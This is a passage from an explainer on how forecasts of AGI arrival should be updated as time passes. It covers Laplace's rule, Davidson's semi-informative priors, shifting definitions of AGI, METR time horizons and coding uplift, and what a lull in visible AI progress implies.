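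Questions about AGI divide in the same way. "Will it arrive in the next year?" is like asking about the next drawer, and it matters to a government deciding whether to have an emergency plan ready. "Will it arrive by 2037?" is like asking about the whole desk, and it matters more to someone choosing between careers that take a decade to show results. A year without AGI can raise the chance that it arrives in the next year, which makes the emergency plan more urgent, while lowering the chance that it arrives by 2037. The short-term rise depends on the periods being about equally likely to bring AGI, and Kokotajlo gave his third term a much lower chance than his second.

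The psychologists gave each of 61 students two such problems, one about each kind of hope. Some problems were about the desk and others about a late-night bus that might have stopped running. Only 12 students got both directions right, and none gave a correct set of three numbers for either kind. About two-thirds of the answers held something fixed that should have changed. One student wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others kept each drawer at 10% and subtracted that amount for each one searched, so the desk's probability fell from 80% to 70% after one drawer and to 10% after seven.

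Either mistake is easy to make with an AGI timeline. Suppose a forecast gave a 76% chance of AGI by January 2037, including 28% for a term that has now passed without it. The first student would still say 76%, and those who subtract would say 48%. The right answer is 67%, because the remaining 48% has to be divided by the 72% chance the forecast gave to AGI not arriving during that term.

Students did better when the researchers described a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked. A third of a new group of 54 answered correctly, but none of the 54 could then solve the bus problem, which has the same structure. In the same picture, Kokotajlo's forecast is a desk with 100 drawers, 24 of them locked because they lie beyond January 2037. If the first term passes without transformative AI, 28 drawers have turned out to be empty. Of the 72 left, 35 belong to the next term.

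### Counting failed years

All these calculations assume that the forecaster already has a distribution. A person with no idea how hard AGI is to build might start instead from the number of years in which people have tried and failed. The classic way to do this is Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the last N days. If you start by treating every possible daily chance as equally plausible, the answer is (N + 1)/(N + 2). By the same rule, something that has failed N times in a row has a 1/(N + 2) chance of succeeding next time.

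Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person and at no greater cost. He counted from 1956, when a summer meeting at Dartmouth College launched the field. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, so the rule implied a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

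Davidson did not believe the result. Before any failures, Laplace's rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance. In 1956 it would have implied a 91% chance of AGI within ten years, and 99% if one counted months instead of years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and the answer should not depend on the choice of calendar unit. So he replaced the rule with a more general one:

chance of success in the next trial = 1 ÷ (N + n/v)

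Here 1/N is the chance of success on the first trial, n is the number of failures since, and v sets how quickly failures lower the chance of success. Davidson calls v the number of virtual successes, as though the forecaster had seen that many successes before the trials began. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. When v is very large, failures hardly matter and the hazard is nearly constant. When v is 1, the forecast has the Pareto shape from the earlier table, and each year without AGI pushes the median two years later. The formula cannot produce the uniform curve, because it contains no date by which AGI must have arrived.

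The forecast depends mostly on the chance of success assigned to the first year. Davidson looked at other ambitious technologies pursued by serious scientific fields, and at inventions that had transformed work. He settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central value. After 64 years without AGI, the chance for the next year falls to 1 in 364, which gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. When he defined a trial by the amount of AI research done instead of by a calendar year, the central estimate rose to 8%. Defining it by growth in computing power raised the estimate to 15%. Both were higher because he expected research and computing power to grow quickly, so that a few years would contain many trials. Combining the methods, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, gave 8% by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from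 1% to 18%.

On this model, the long absence of AGI is weak evidence that it won't arrive soon. Sixty-four years of failure cut the central estimate of its annual chance by less than a fifth. Six more years without AGI, to the end of 2026, would lower it from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. Davidson concluded that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have thought, before the field began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

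A reader of the explainer *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that AI research never had a clear-cut "first trial", and called the whole approach useless. That seems too harsh. Davidson argues that the trials need not be real, because the formula can be treated as a probability curve over the total effort AGI will take. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, the chance of success on the next trial in these models was within a factor of two of the chance his formula gave.

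The stronger objection, which Davidson lists himself, is that a count of failed years leaves out how close AGI is and how fast it is approaching. His imaginary forecaster went into isolation in 1956 and has heard only how much work has gone into AI and that AGI does not exist. Given the same inputs, she would make the same forecast whether the best system in 2026 was GPT-6 Astra or a chess program. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term probabilities of AGI too high, because the systems of the day fell so far short of it, but by late 2026 the omission probably makes them too low. Counting failed years is a reasonable place to start for someone who knows nothing about the technology, but almost everyone who publishes an AI forecast knows more than that.

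### "Always twenty years away"

The old complaint that AGI is always twenty years away has some support in the record. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950 and found that 34 of them were for 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, judged by eye from a chart that the median forecast had moved later by about one year per calendar year.

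Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts do no better than anyone else, has not held up. They reported that 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts had chosen dates 16 to 25 years away. But according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, they had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert. A few people, including Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. When Armstrong redid the analysis with better categories, he still found that AI researchers and futurists favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead, although he had very little data.

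AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* cut the collection to 65 predictions by removing duplicates and other doubtful entries. The predicted number of years until AI was similar for predictions made before and after 2000, and its correlation with the date of the prediction was only 0.13. The exceptions were the six predictions from before 1980, which all placed AI unusually soon. Most of the others were made within twenty years of one another, so their similarity is not surprising.

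These are mostly single predictions by different people, so they don't show individuals repeatedly postponing the same date. Some of the pattern may come from who chooses to speak. People who think AI is two centuries away have little reason to announce it, and AI Impacts found that public predictions tended to be about a decade earlier than survey answers from similar groups. If the people who speak up in each generation are those who expect AI in about twenty years, the collected predictions will always put it about that far away.

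Even a forecaster who keeps saying "twenty years" may be doing so in good faith. If she gives AGI a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, provided it hasn't already, her median stays twenty years away for as long as AGI fails to arrive. A forecaster who relied only on the number of years without AGI would have pushed her date back even faster. Under Laplace's rule, her median would have been 21 years away in 1976, 41 in 1996 and 61 in 2016. Someone who stayed at twenty years throughout must have either seen encouraging news that offset the failures or been sure of the annual chance from the beginning.

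A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of AGI each year if it hasn't yet arrived, and whose median forecast is twenty years gives a 50% chance that twenty years will pass without it. Someone who said "twenty years" in 1960, 1980 and 2000 has seen that happen three times in a row, which had a one in eight chance. That isn't unlikely enough to discredit the forecaster, but it should have raised the probability of the view that AGI was more than sixty years off. An observer who gave that view 10% in 1960, and the constant hazard 90%, should have given it 47% by 2020.

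A forecast that keeps being pushed back becomes hard to excuse much sooner if it always puts the event a short time away. According to critics of technology executives, Elon Musk said in nearly every year from 2015 to 2025 that Tesla's cars would drive themselves within about a year. If each statement had a 50% chance of being right, the chance of ten misses in a row would be about one in a thousand. A constant hazard therefore doesn't excuse these statements, which were either careless or not really forecasts.

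The same critics accuse Amodei of always putting AGI two or three years away, as a company head might do to please investors. In 2023 he said that a model that could pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation might be two or three years off. About eighteen months later he gave 2026 or 2027 for his "country of geniuses". Defenders reply that talking like an educated person and doing original research are different milestones, which seems right. Even if they were the same, only eighteen months had passed. If AGI had even odds of arriving within two and a half years, and a constant hazard rate, there would be about a two-in-three chance that it had not arrived by then.

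Amodei's "almost certainly no later than 2030" is harder to push back as time passes. A forecaster who sets an outer limit can't defend a later date by saying that the chance of reaching the milestone in any given year, if it hasn't been reached already, is constant. That chance has to rise as the limit approaches. Suppose "almost certainly" left 5% for the years after 2030, and 2030 itself held 10%. If the milestone hadn't been reached by the start of 2030, the chance of reaching it that year would be 10/15, or 67%. A forecaster who instead moved the date two years later would be abandoning the old forecast, and should say so.

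Since 2020, the complaint has not fitted the public forecasts well. The Metaculus median for general AI has fallen from about forty years away to about six, a much larger drop than the number of years that have passed.

Kokotajlo's record fits the complaint better. His median was four or five years away at the end of 2022 and again in November 2025. On a curve shaped like his March 2026 forecast, three years without AGI would produce most of that three-year slip, though his definition of AGI also changed in between. The timing fits less well, because his date hardly moved until early 2025 and then slipped from 2028 to December 2030 in the nine months after April. On the same curve, nine months without AGI would remove at most seven or eight percentage points of probability and move the median by less than half a year, so the passage of time does not account for the other two years or so.

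## Uncertainty about what form transformative AI will take

The arrival of AGI is much less clearly defined than the calculations so far assume, since they treat it as an event anyone would recognise when it happened. A forecast date can't be more stable than the forecaster's idea of the event, and some published forecasts have moved because that idea changed.

### The edge of the cloud

Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain and superintelligence to the clear air above it. From the valley, hikers can talk sensibly about being inside the cloud, and they pack ropes for the poor visibility and cameras for the view from above. Hours later they walk into a faint haze, which gradually thickens and then clears. They were certainly in the cloud at some point, but none of them could name the minute they entered it. Ord thinks the concepts of AGI and superintelligence are useful for planning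 from a distance but become less useful close up. He also thinks the haze has begun. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best existing systems should count as AGI. Ord sets the bar higher but considers the question debatable.

The imprecise definition of AGI matters more as its expected arrival gets closer. Suppose reasonable people would disagree by up to three years about when AGI arrived. A forecaster whose median is thirty years away can ignore that disagreement. If her median is two years away, the disagreement is longer than the time she expects to wait, and her choice of definition may matter more than anything she learns about AI this year.

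Ord tries to avoid the problem by forecasting dramatic change instead. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress. One reader objected that these events differ greatly from one another and that each is as vague as AGI. It is unclear, for instance, how anyone would tell whether people were permanently unemployable or just unemployed. The reader expected people to argue for years about whether AI had crossed such a threshold.

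Ord granted that his milestones were vague and might be reached at different times, but he knew of no crisp definition that would serve the same purpose. He wants to know the deadline for work such as making AI safe. If he instead forecast something checkable, such as when AI could replace people in 99% of current remote jobs, he would also have to forecast how that date relates to the deadline. The date would also depend heavily on the last 1% of jobs, which people might keep because of legal responsibility or personal relationships. Ord's reply seems right for planning, but it doesn't help anyone who later wants to check whether his forecast was good.

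Two people checking the same vague forecast might reach opposite verdicts from the same events, because each has to fill in the missing parts. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. That autumn, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt tried to work out what would prove this wrong. He inferred that such an AI could do virtually all AI research without human help, along with most remote scientific research and white-collar work. He charitably read "early 2027" as the first half of the year. Anthropic's statements ranged from "we expect" to "could", so he assumed they meant a probability of about 50%. On his reading, the prediction clearly fails if AI can do none of these things by the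 start of July 2027. At the time, he gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

### How a few words move a date by decades

The AI Impacts survey of 2023 shows how much the wording of a question matters. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, meaning every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that are better and cheaper at every task should be able to do every job. Yet the two forecasts are 69 years apart, and in the 2022 survey they were 104 years apart.

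Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires the economy to adopt the machines after someone invents them. They cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. Even that delay is much shorter than the 69-year gap, and software can spread faster than electric motors, as ChatGPT did when it reached 100 million users within two months. Adoption therefore probably explains only part of the gap. The rest may come from the wording, since "every task" suggests a list of abilities while "every occupation" suggests judges, nurses and priests.

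Both figures are now out of date, and later surveys are hard to compare with them. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median of 2050 in the spring of 2026, three years later than the 2047 figure from 2023, despite the progress in between. But the institute asked different people about a different milestone, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become more sceptical.

Forecasting platforms avoid some of this vagueness by writing checkable criteria. Sarma and colleagues point out that these criteria set a narrower target, which is easier to reach, so the platforms' dates are likely to be earlier than those from surveys. Definitions also affect decisions. In war games in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

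### From coder to superintelligence

Because it is unclear what counts as transformative AI, the AI Futures Project forecasts separate dates for several milestones, including the Automated Coder, top-expert-level AI and superintelligence (AI that is better than people at practically everything).

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast was mid-2028 for an Automated Coder and about mid-2029 for top-expert-level AI. His 80% interval for superintelligence that spring ran from 2027 to 2195. A journalist could truthfully report any of these as his AI timeline.

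Forecasters can agree on when AI will reach one milestone and still disagree by years about the next, so the time between milestones needs its own forecast. In an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do all of a small business's taxes, including chasing receipts and emailing people for invoices. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does in any white-collar work. Kokotajlo replied that they hardly disagreed about the taxes, but that he expected learning on the job by the end of 2028 as well. He thought superhuman coders would speed up research so much that an advance that seemed likely to come in 2032 would arrive in the same year as the coders.

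Greenblatt expected slower progress from automated engineering to powerful AI. In his Redwood Research essay on Anthropic's prediction, he thought it reasonably likely that powerful AI would come more than a year after AI had fully automated engineering, and perhaps as much as four years after. Engineers who worked ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power. Brendan Halstead, one of Lifland's co-authors on the August update, built his uncertainty about the speed of this progress into his forecast. In each simulated future, he set the maximum time between an Automated Coder and top-expert-level AI at two years, five years or ten years, or set no maximum, with equal chances. In about a quarter of the simulations he also set a minimum of six months, in case research has bottlenecks that the model leaves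 out.

### Choosing a yardstick

Forecasters can't directly measure how close a milestone is, so they track a quantity that should rise as it gets closer. The best known is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to an AI model. The model succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, and its time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time.

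A model's time horizon depends on the success rate required. In autumn 2025, Greenblatt calculated that METR's trend would reach 16 hours at 50% success by the end of 2026, but only 3 hours at 80%. The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Greenblatt later estimated that it is 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks, so a model with a ten-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have one of about 200 hours, or five working weeks. By his estimate for Redwood Research, the same model would manage only three to five hours on tasks picked at random from an AI company's internal work.

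Naam suggests that the horizon is shorter in real work because benchmarks need tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, which favours tidy problems over messy ones. He also thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, while Greenblatt put it at a factor of two or three and saw no sign of rapid growth. The disagreement matters because a constant gap would push the forecast date back by a fixed number of months, while a widening one would push it back more the further ahead the forecaster looked.

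Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model relied on time horizons to decide how capable an Automated Coder would have to be. Lifland and colleagues then explained that they were dissatisfied with this approach because nobody knows which time horizon an Automated Coder needs, and perhaps no finite one would be enough. Forecasters also disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as models improve. If horizons double every four months, raising the requirement from one month of work to ten years delays the milestone by more than two years. METR's tasks are too short to settle the matter. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

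The project therefore added two other yardsticks, coding uplift and revenue. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. The simplest version of the calculation is:

time remaining = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The next table varies the starting uplift and keeps his other two estimates.

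| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis for the figure | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

By contrast, raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the value the full model gives, delays the milestone by less than four months. Using coding uplift therefore makes the forecast less sensitive to what counts as an Automated Coder and more sensitive to how much AI helps programmers now. That seems better, since researchers can study present uplift, although it is still hard to measure. Anthropic's staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, and METR thinks its study gave low figures because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

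The revenue method extrapolates the relationship between the leading AI developer's annual revenue and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of test scores. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters also guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to count, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers. Lifland and colleagues combine the three methods in a mixture that gives coding uplift the most weight.

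Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave nearly the same date "independently". He may be somewhat overconfident. He and his co-authors admit that they could have subconsciously chosen inputs that favored their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before he chose his inputs.

When a prediction fails, forecasters may be tempted to blame the measure they used. When the AI Futures Project compared events with *AI 2027* in August, the largest error concerned how much the public cared about AI. A survey showed no increase, but AI seemed much more prominent to the forecasters, who wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. One reader trusted the survey more, reasoning that people who work on AI mostly notice those who react to it. One of the forecasters agreed that, without other evidence, people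 should trust the measure they had chosen beforehand.

By November the project's main evidence was METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. This is closer to what the forecasters want to know, since the milestone they now emphasise is AI that automates research. But outsiders can't check most of it, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

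### Passing the test without reaching the milestone

Benchmarks can also become too easy to measure further progress. Sarma and colleagues found that AI systems often reach the ceiling of a leading benchmark within two years of its release. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, reached that point in little more than a year. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so some of the earlier scores were based on flawed problems.

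ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported two scores for Astra, which differed because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the test. The foundation said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

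Someone who had promised in March to count any system that solved ARC-AGI-3 as AGI would now have to do so or abandon that definition. Abandoning it can be reasonable, because the way a system passes may show that the test required less than people thought. But if the forecaster gave only a 5% chance in March to scores this high by September, she should still take into account that progress was faster than she expected, even if she decides that AGI requires more.

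Scoring several abilities separately reduces the risk of mistaking one impressive result for general intelligence. Sarma and colleagues describe Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, which compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition. By this measure, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with critical weaknesses in areas such as long-term memory.

### Known routes and unknown ones

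Memory is also central to a disagreement about how developers will build transformative AI. In his June 2025 essay, Patel argued that language models lack something essential because they don't improve with practice as an employee does. He compared instructing them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. He saw no obvious way to add continual learning to existing models. Greenblatt replied that the difference was one of degree. He said that AI was worse than people at judging its own work and learned less from each example, but was improving at both. He thought developers might not need a fundamentally new method.

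A forecaster who can't decide between these views should average their forecasts, weighting each by how likely she thinks the view is to be right. Suppose she gives 60% to the view that scaling up present methods will be enough, and a 50% chance of success within three years if it is. She gives 40% to the view that AI needs a new method, and a 10% chance of success in that time if it does. Her overall forecast is then a 34% chance of success within three years.

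0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%

Suppose a much larger model disappoints, and this result was twice as likely if scaling is failing as if it is working. Her odds in favour of scaling fall from 3:2 to 3:4, a probability of 43%, and her total falls to 27%. Equally strong good news would have raised her probability for scaling to 75% and her total to 40%. If she changes only the weights, her total stays between 10% and 50%, however dramatic the news. To leave that range, she needs evidence about how fast one of the routes is progressing.

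The calculation treats the routes as separate, but they may not be. In his argument about learning on the job, Kokotajlo suggests that scaling could produce superhuman coders that then find the missing method. If so, forecasters should also raise the 10% when coding is successfully automated, or they will predict transformative AI too late.

Transformative AI may come from an approach that a forecaster hasn't thought of. Ord points out that nine years before his essay, there were no large language models, and nobody had published the transformer, the design they rely on. Someone listing possible approaches at the start of 2017 would have left out the one the field took.

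Suppose the forecaster sets aside 10% for unlisted routes and shrinks the other two weights in proportion. Her total is then between 31% and 36% if the unlisted routes have anywhere from no chance to a 50% chance of success within three years, so the near-term forecast hardly changes. The reserve has a greater effect on how she interprets surprises. Without it, she has to count any evidence against scaling as evidence for the one alternative on her list, even when neither route explains it well. If she keeps the reserve and sees something that had a 5% chance under each listed route and a 20% chance under something else, she should raise the weight on unlisted routes from 10% to 31%.

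Transformative AI could arrive earlier or later than expected if it comes by an unknown route. Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that breakthroughs large enough to break the trend in AI happen about once every ten years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next three years is about 26%. Few of these breakthroughs would lead directly to transformative AI, but a forecaster who only extrapolates from present methods leaves out all of them.

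### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Governments and companies may also decide to delay AI. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its date forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues consider this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

Making a forecast conditional on whether governments slow AI development makes it steadier. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI within three years if nobody slows development and a 10% chance if governments do. If she thinks a slowdown is 30% likely, her overall forecast is 38%. If a new treaty proposal raises the chance of a slowdown to 60%, her overall forecast falls to 26%. Her view of the technology has not changed, and her forecast for a world without a slowdown is still 50%.

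People need different forecasts for different purposes. Someone choosing a career wants to know what will happen, including the effects of politics. A government considering a slowdown needs conditional forecasts, one with the slowdown and one without it, because the difference between them shows what the slowdown would achieve. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions like these, and observe that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts partly because most forecasts don't show how a decision would change the outcome.

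A conditional forecast is harder to test. If governments restrict AI in 2027 and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears, Lifland and colleagues' November forecast will have been neither right nor wrong. Its condition was "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which differs slightly from the August wording. A collapse in investment would slow development without anyone intending it, so it would arguably break the August condition but not the November one. Forecasters should decide in advance how to treat such cases, because otherwise they could use any delay to excuse a wrong forecast.

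A forecast for futures without a slowdown also differs from a forecast of how fast AI could advance, because governments are most likely to step in when AI is advancing quickly. Suppose AI could reach AGI within three years in half of all possible futures, and governments would prevent it in 60% of those futures but would not step in otherwise. AGI would then arrive within three years in only 29% of the futures without a slowdown, because that group excludes the fast futures in which governments stepped in. A forecaster who means that the technology has a 50% chance of being ready by then should say that her forecast assumes governments would not step in even if progress alarmed them.

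## When a lack of visible progress is evidence

The forecaster on the island learned only that AGI had not arrived. Most forecasters also see what AI companies release, and the companies may go months without releasing anything that seems dramatic. A quiet period like this is evidence for later dates only to the extent that it is more likely if AGI is far off than if it is near. If the companies would probably have had nothing dramatic to show either way, the forecaster should adjust the forecast only slightly, to account for the time that has passed.

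### What a silent quarter is worth

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is developing either fast or slowly, and gives each possibility a 50% chance. Visible breakthroughs come at random, on average twice a year if development is fast and once a year if it is slow. For random events that average r a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−rt). The chance of three months without a breakthrough is therefore 61% if development is fast and 78% if it is slow. The likelihood ratio is 61/78, or 0.78, so after three such months her probability of fast development falls from 50% to 44%.

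A whole silent year has a 14% chance in the fast world and a 37% chance in the slow one, so it lowers the fast world to 27%. If breakthroughs do come, each one doubles the odds:

odds on the fast world = original odds × 2ⁿ × e^(−t)

Here n is the number of breakthroughs and t is the number of years she has watched. One breakthrough offsets the evidence from about eight months without one.

Her forecast for AGI changes less than her view of which world she is in. Suppose she gives AGI a 50% chance within five years in the fast world and 15% in the slow one. Her overall forecast starts at about 32%. Leaving aside the time that has passed, it falls by about two percentage points, to 30%, after a quarter without visible progress, and to 24% after a year without any.

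Breakthroughs tend to come in clusters. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin (2026) describes a jump with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, equal to about six months of progress in three on the company's own index of test scores. Over the next two months, the pace seemed to return to normal. Wiblin suspects that Anthropic had trained a much bigger model from scratch, which companies do only every year or two, when they have enough new chips. Two data points are too few to confirm this, but if he is right, forecasters should expect lulls between jumps even when AI is advancing quickly.

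The table shows how clustering changes the example. In the middle row, breakthroughs always come in pairs, perhaps because rivals respond to one another's releases within weeks. In the last row, they come only with big releases at the end of every sixth month. Each release brings an average of one breakthrough in the fast world and half a breakthrough in the slow one.

| How breakthroughs arrive | Fast world after 3 silent months | After 6 | After 12 |
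| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random, one at a time | 44% | 38% | 27% |
| At random, in pairs | 47% | 44% | 38% |
| Only with six-monthly releases | 50% | 38% | 27% |

With a fixed release calendar, she learns nothing in the months between releases, and then her estimate falls from 50% to 38% in a day when a release disappoints. By the end of the year, her estimate is the same as it would have been otherwise. The effect is more lasting if breakthroughs come in pairs, because a silent year in the fast world then means that one expected pair failed to appear, which is more likely than two separate breakthroughs both failing to appear.

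### When a specific prediction fails

Silence is weak evidence in this example because even the fast world often goes three months without a breakthrough. A forecaster learns much more when a result that was very likely under the fast view fails to appear. Suppose AI had an 80% chance of passing a certain test by the end of August under the fast view, and a 10% chance under the slow view. The chance of no pass by then was 20% under the fast view and 90% under the slow one. If August ends without a pass, the probability of the fast view drops from 50% to 18%, a bigger fall than a whole silent year produced.

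A prediction can fail even when AI news is plentiful. Naam's evidence of slow growth in OpenAI's real work comes from June to October 2026, months full of dramatic AI news. He compares specific numbers with the *AI 2027* scenario and extrapolations of METR's chart, which makes his evidence better than a general impression that little is happening. How strongly it counts against a forecaster still depends on what that forecaster predicted. If they always expected AI to do worse on messy work, their forecast was less wrong than Naam suggests.

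Predictions like these are most useful if people make them in advance. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a sceptical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, made one about ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles meant to be a low bar for AI. It said that if systems failed to get a high score over the next several years, that would indicate slow progress. It also accepted that a high score would be a step toward AGI, though no score would prove that a system was AGI. GPT-6 Astra has since done well on the successor test, ARC-AGI-3. That result should count as evidence of fast progress for anyone who would have treated a failure as evidence of slow progress.

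### The second half of 2025

Forecasters responded most clearly to a lull in 2025. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, had led many people to expect AGI sooner. By autumn, most people who changed their forecasts were moving them later.

In his Redwood Research essay on GPT-5, Greenblatt explained why he now thought it less likely that AI could fully automate AI research within a few years. He had thought very fast progress was plausible, which might have meant a time horizon of 8 hours on METR's tasks by August, at 50% success. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, METR measured its horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

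He lowered his probability for the years before 2029 by ten points but for the whole period to 2033 by only five, so his probability for the four years in between rose from 25% to 30%. This fits the evidence, because the lack of an 8-hour model counted against very fast progress, but the growth in time horizons also counted against AI progress being about to level off. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 210 days over the longer record.

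The size of the change also looks reasonable. Suppose an 8-hour model had a 50% chance of appearing by August if AI was going to automate its own research before 2029, and a 10% chance if not. The likelihood ratio for its absence is then 50/90, which lowers a 25% forecast to 16%.

Greenblatt also thought an early date would probably require AI to succeed at 80% of month-long tasks by the start of 2028. The time horizon would then have to double every 96 days, which he gave about a 25% chance. Even if that happened, he expected more than a year to pass before AI could do all research engineering. A reader asked whether he was making too much of GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run. Greenblatt answered on the Redwood Research blog that GPT-5 had mostly prompted him to write up what he had concluded from the whole year. This seems a good answer, since a single release could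 have disappointed for many reasons.

In January 2026, Wiblin recorded an episode of the podcast he hosts for 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on careers. The episode gave a longer list of reasons why people had changed their forecast dates (80,000 Hours, 2026). Many had hoped that training AI on mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, would also make it better at messier jobs such as booking a flight, but it mostly didn't. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his own timeline, because it nearly ruled out one route to very rapid progress.

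Wiblin's other reasons were more about what would happen next. More than two-thirds of the gain from reasoning models seemed to come from giving them longer to think. Companies could go from almost no thinking time to a minute, but the world didn't have enough chips to go on to ten minutes or a hundred for ordinary use. Training by trial and error also used enormous amounts of computing power, because a model might write hundreds of pages and learn only whether its final answer was right. And AI still didn't learn on the job. Patel had written on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in June that spending perhaps a hundred hours building small AI tools for his own production work had made him expect AGI later.

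Some forecasters had predicted that mathematical training would carry over. They were right to give weight to its failure to do so, though those who had never counted on it had less reason to change their forecasts. Patel's hundred hours with the models are also better evidence than an absence of news, because he tried specific jobs and the models did them badly, but this was one person's experience with a few tools.

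The argument from cost was weaker, even given what people knew at the time. According to the same episode, OpenAI paid about $4,500 a question to pass a reasoning test in late 2024 and matched the result a year later for $11. When costs fall 400-fold in a year, a method that is too expensive today may soon be affordable. Wiblin said he wasn't very confident in the argument either, since AI companies had always found something new to scale up when an old method reached its limits.

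It was a mistake to conclude from GPT-5 that progress had stalled. According to Wiblin's later account, the model was exactly on the existing trend, although the public thought it was a flop. Someone expecting steady progress would have predicted a model on the trend, so GPT-5 should have lowered the probability of both very fast progress and a standstill. The Epoch Capabilities Index also gave evidence against a standstill, because its best score has grown about twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before.

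Some people ended 2025 with later dates than they had held before the reasoning models appeared, which is harder to justify. Those models were a gain, even if companies could not repeat it. On most forecast curves, a year without AGI would explain a date up to about a year later. Any further delay had to come from bad news that outweighed everything the new models could do. In a February 2026 update, 80,000 Hours said the swing from urgency to calm had probably gone too far, and that the swing back was probably going too far as well.

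### What METR's chart could and could not show

The swing back began with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. According to Wiblin, the well-known programmer Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents "slop" in October and expected that making them work would take a decade. Two months later he described the new agents as a powerful alien tool.

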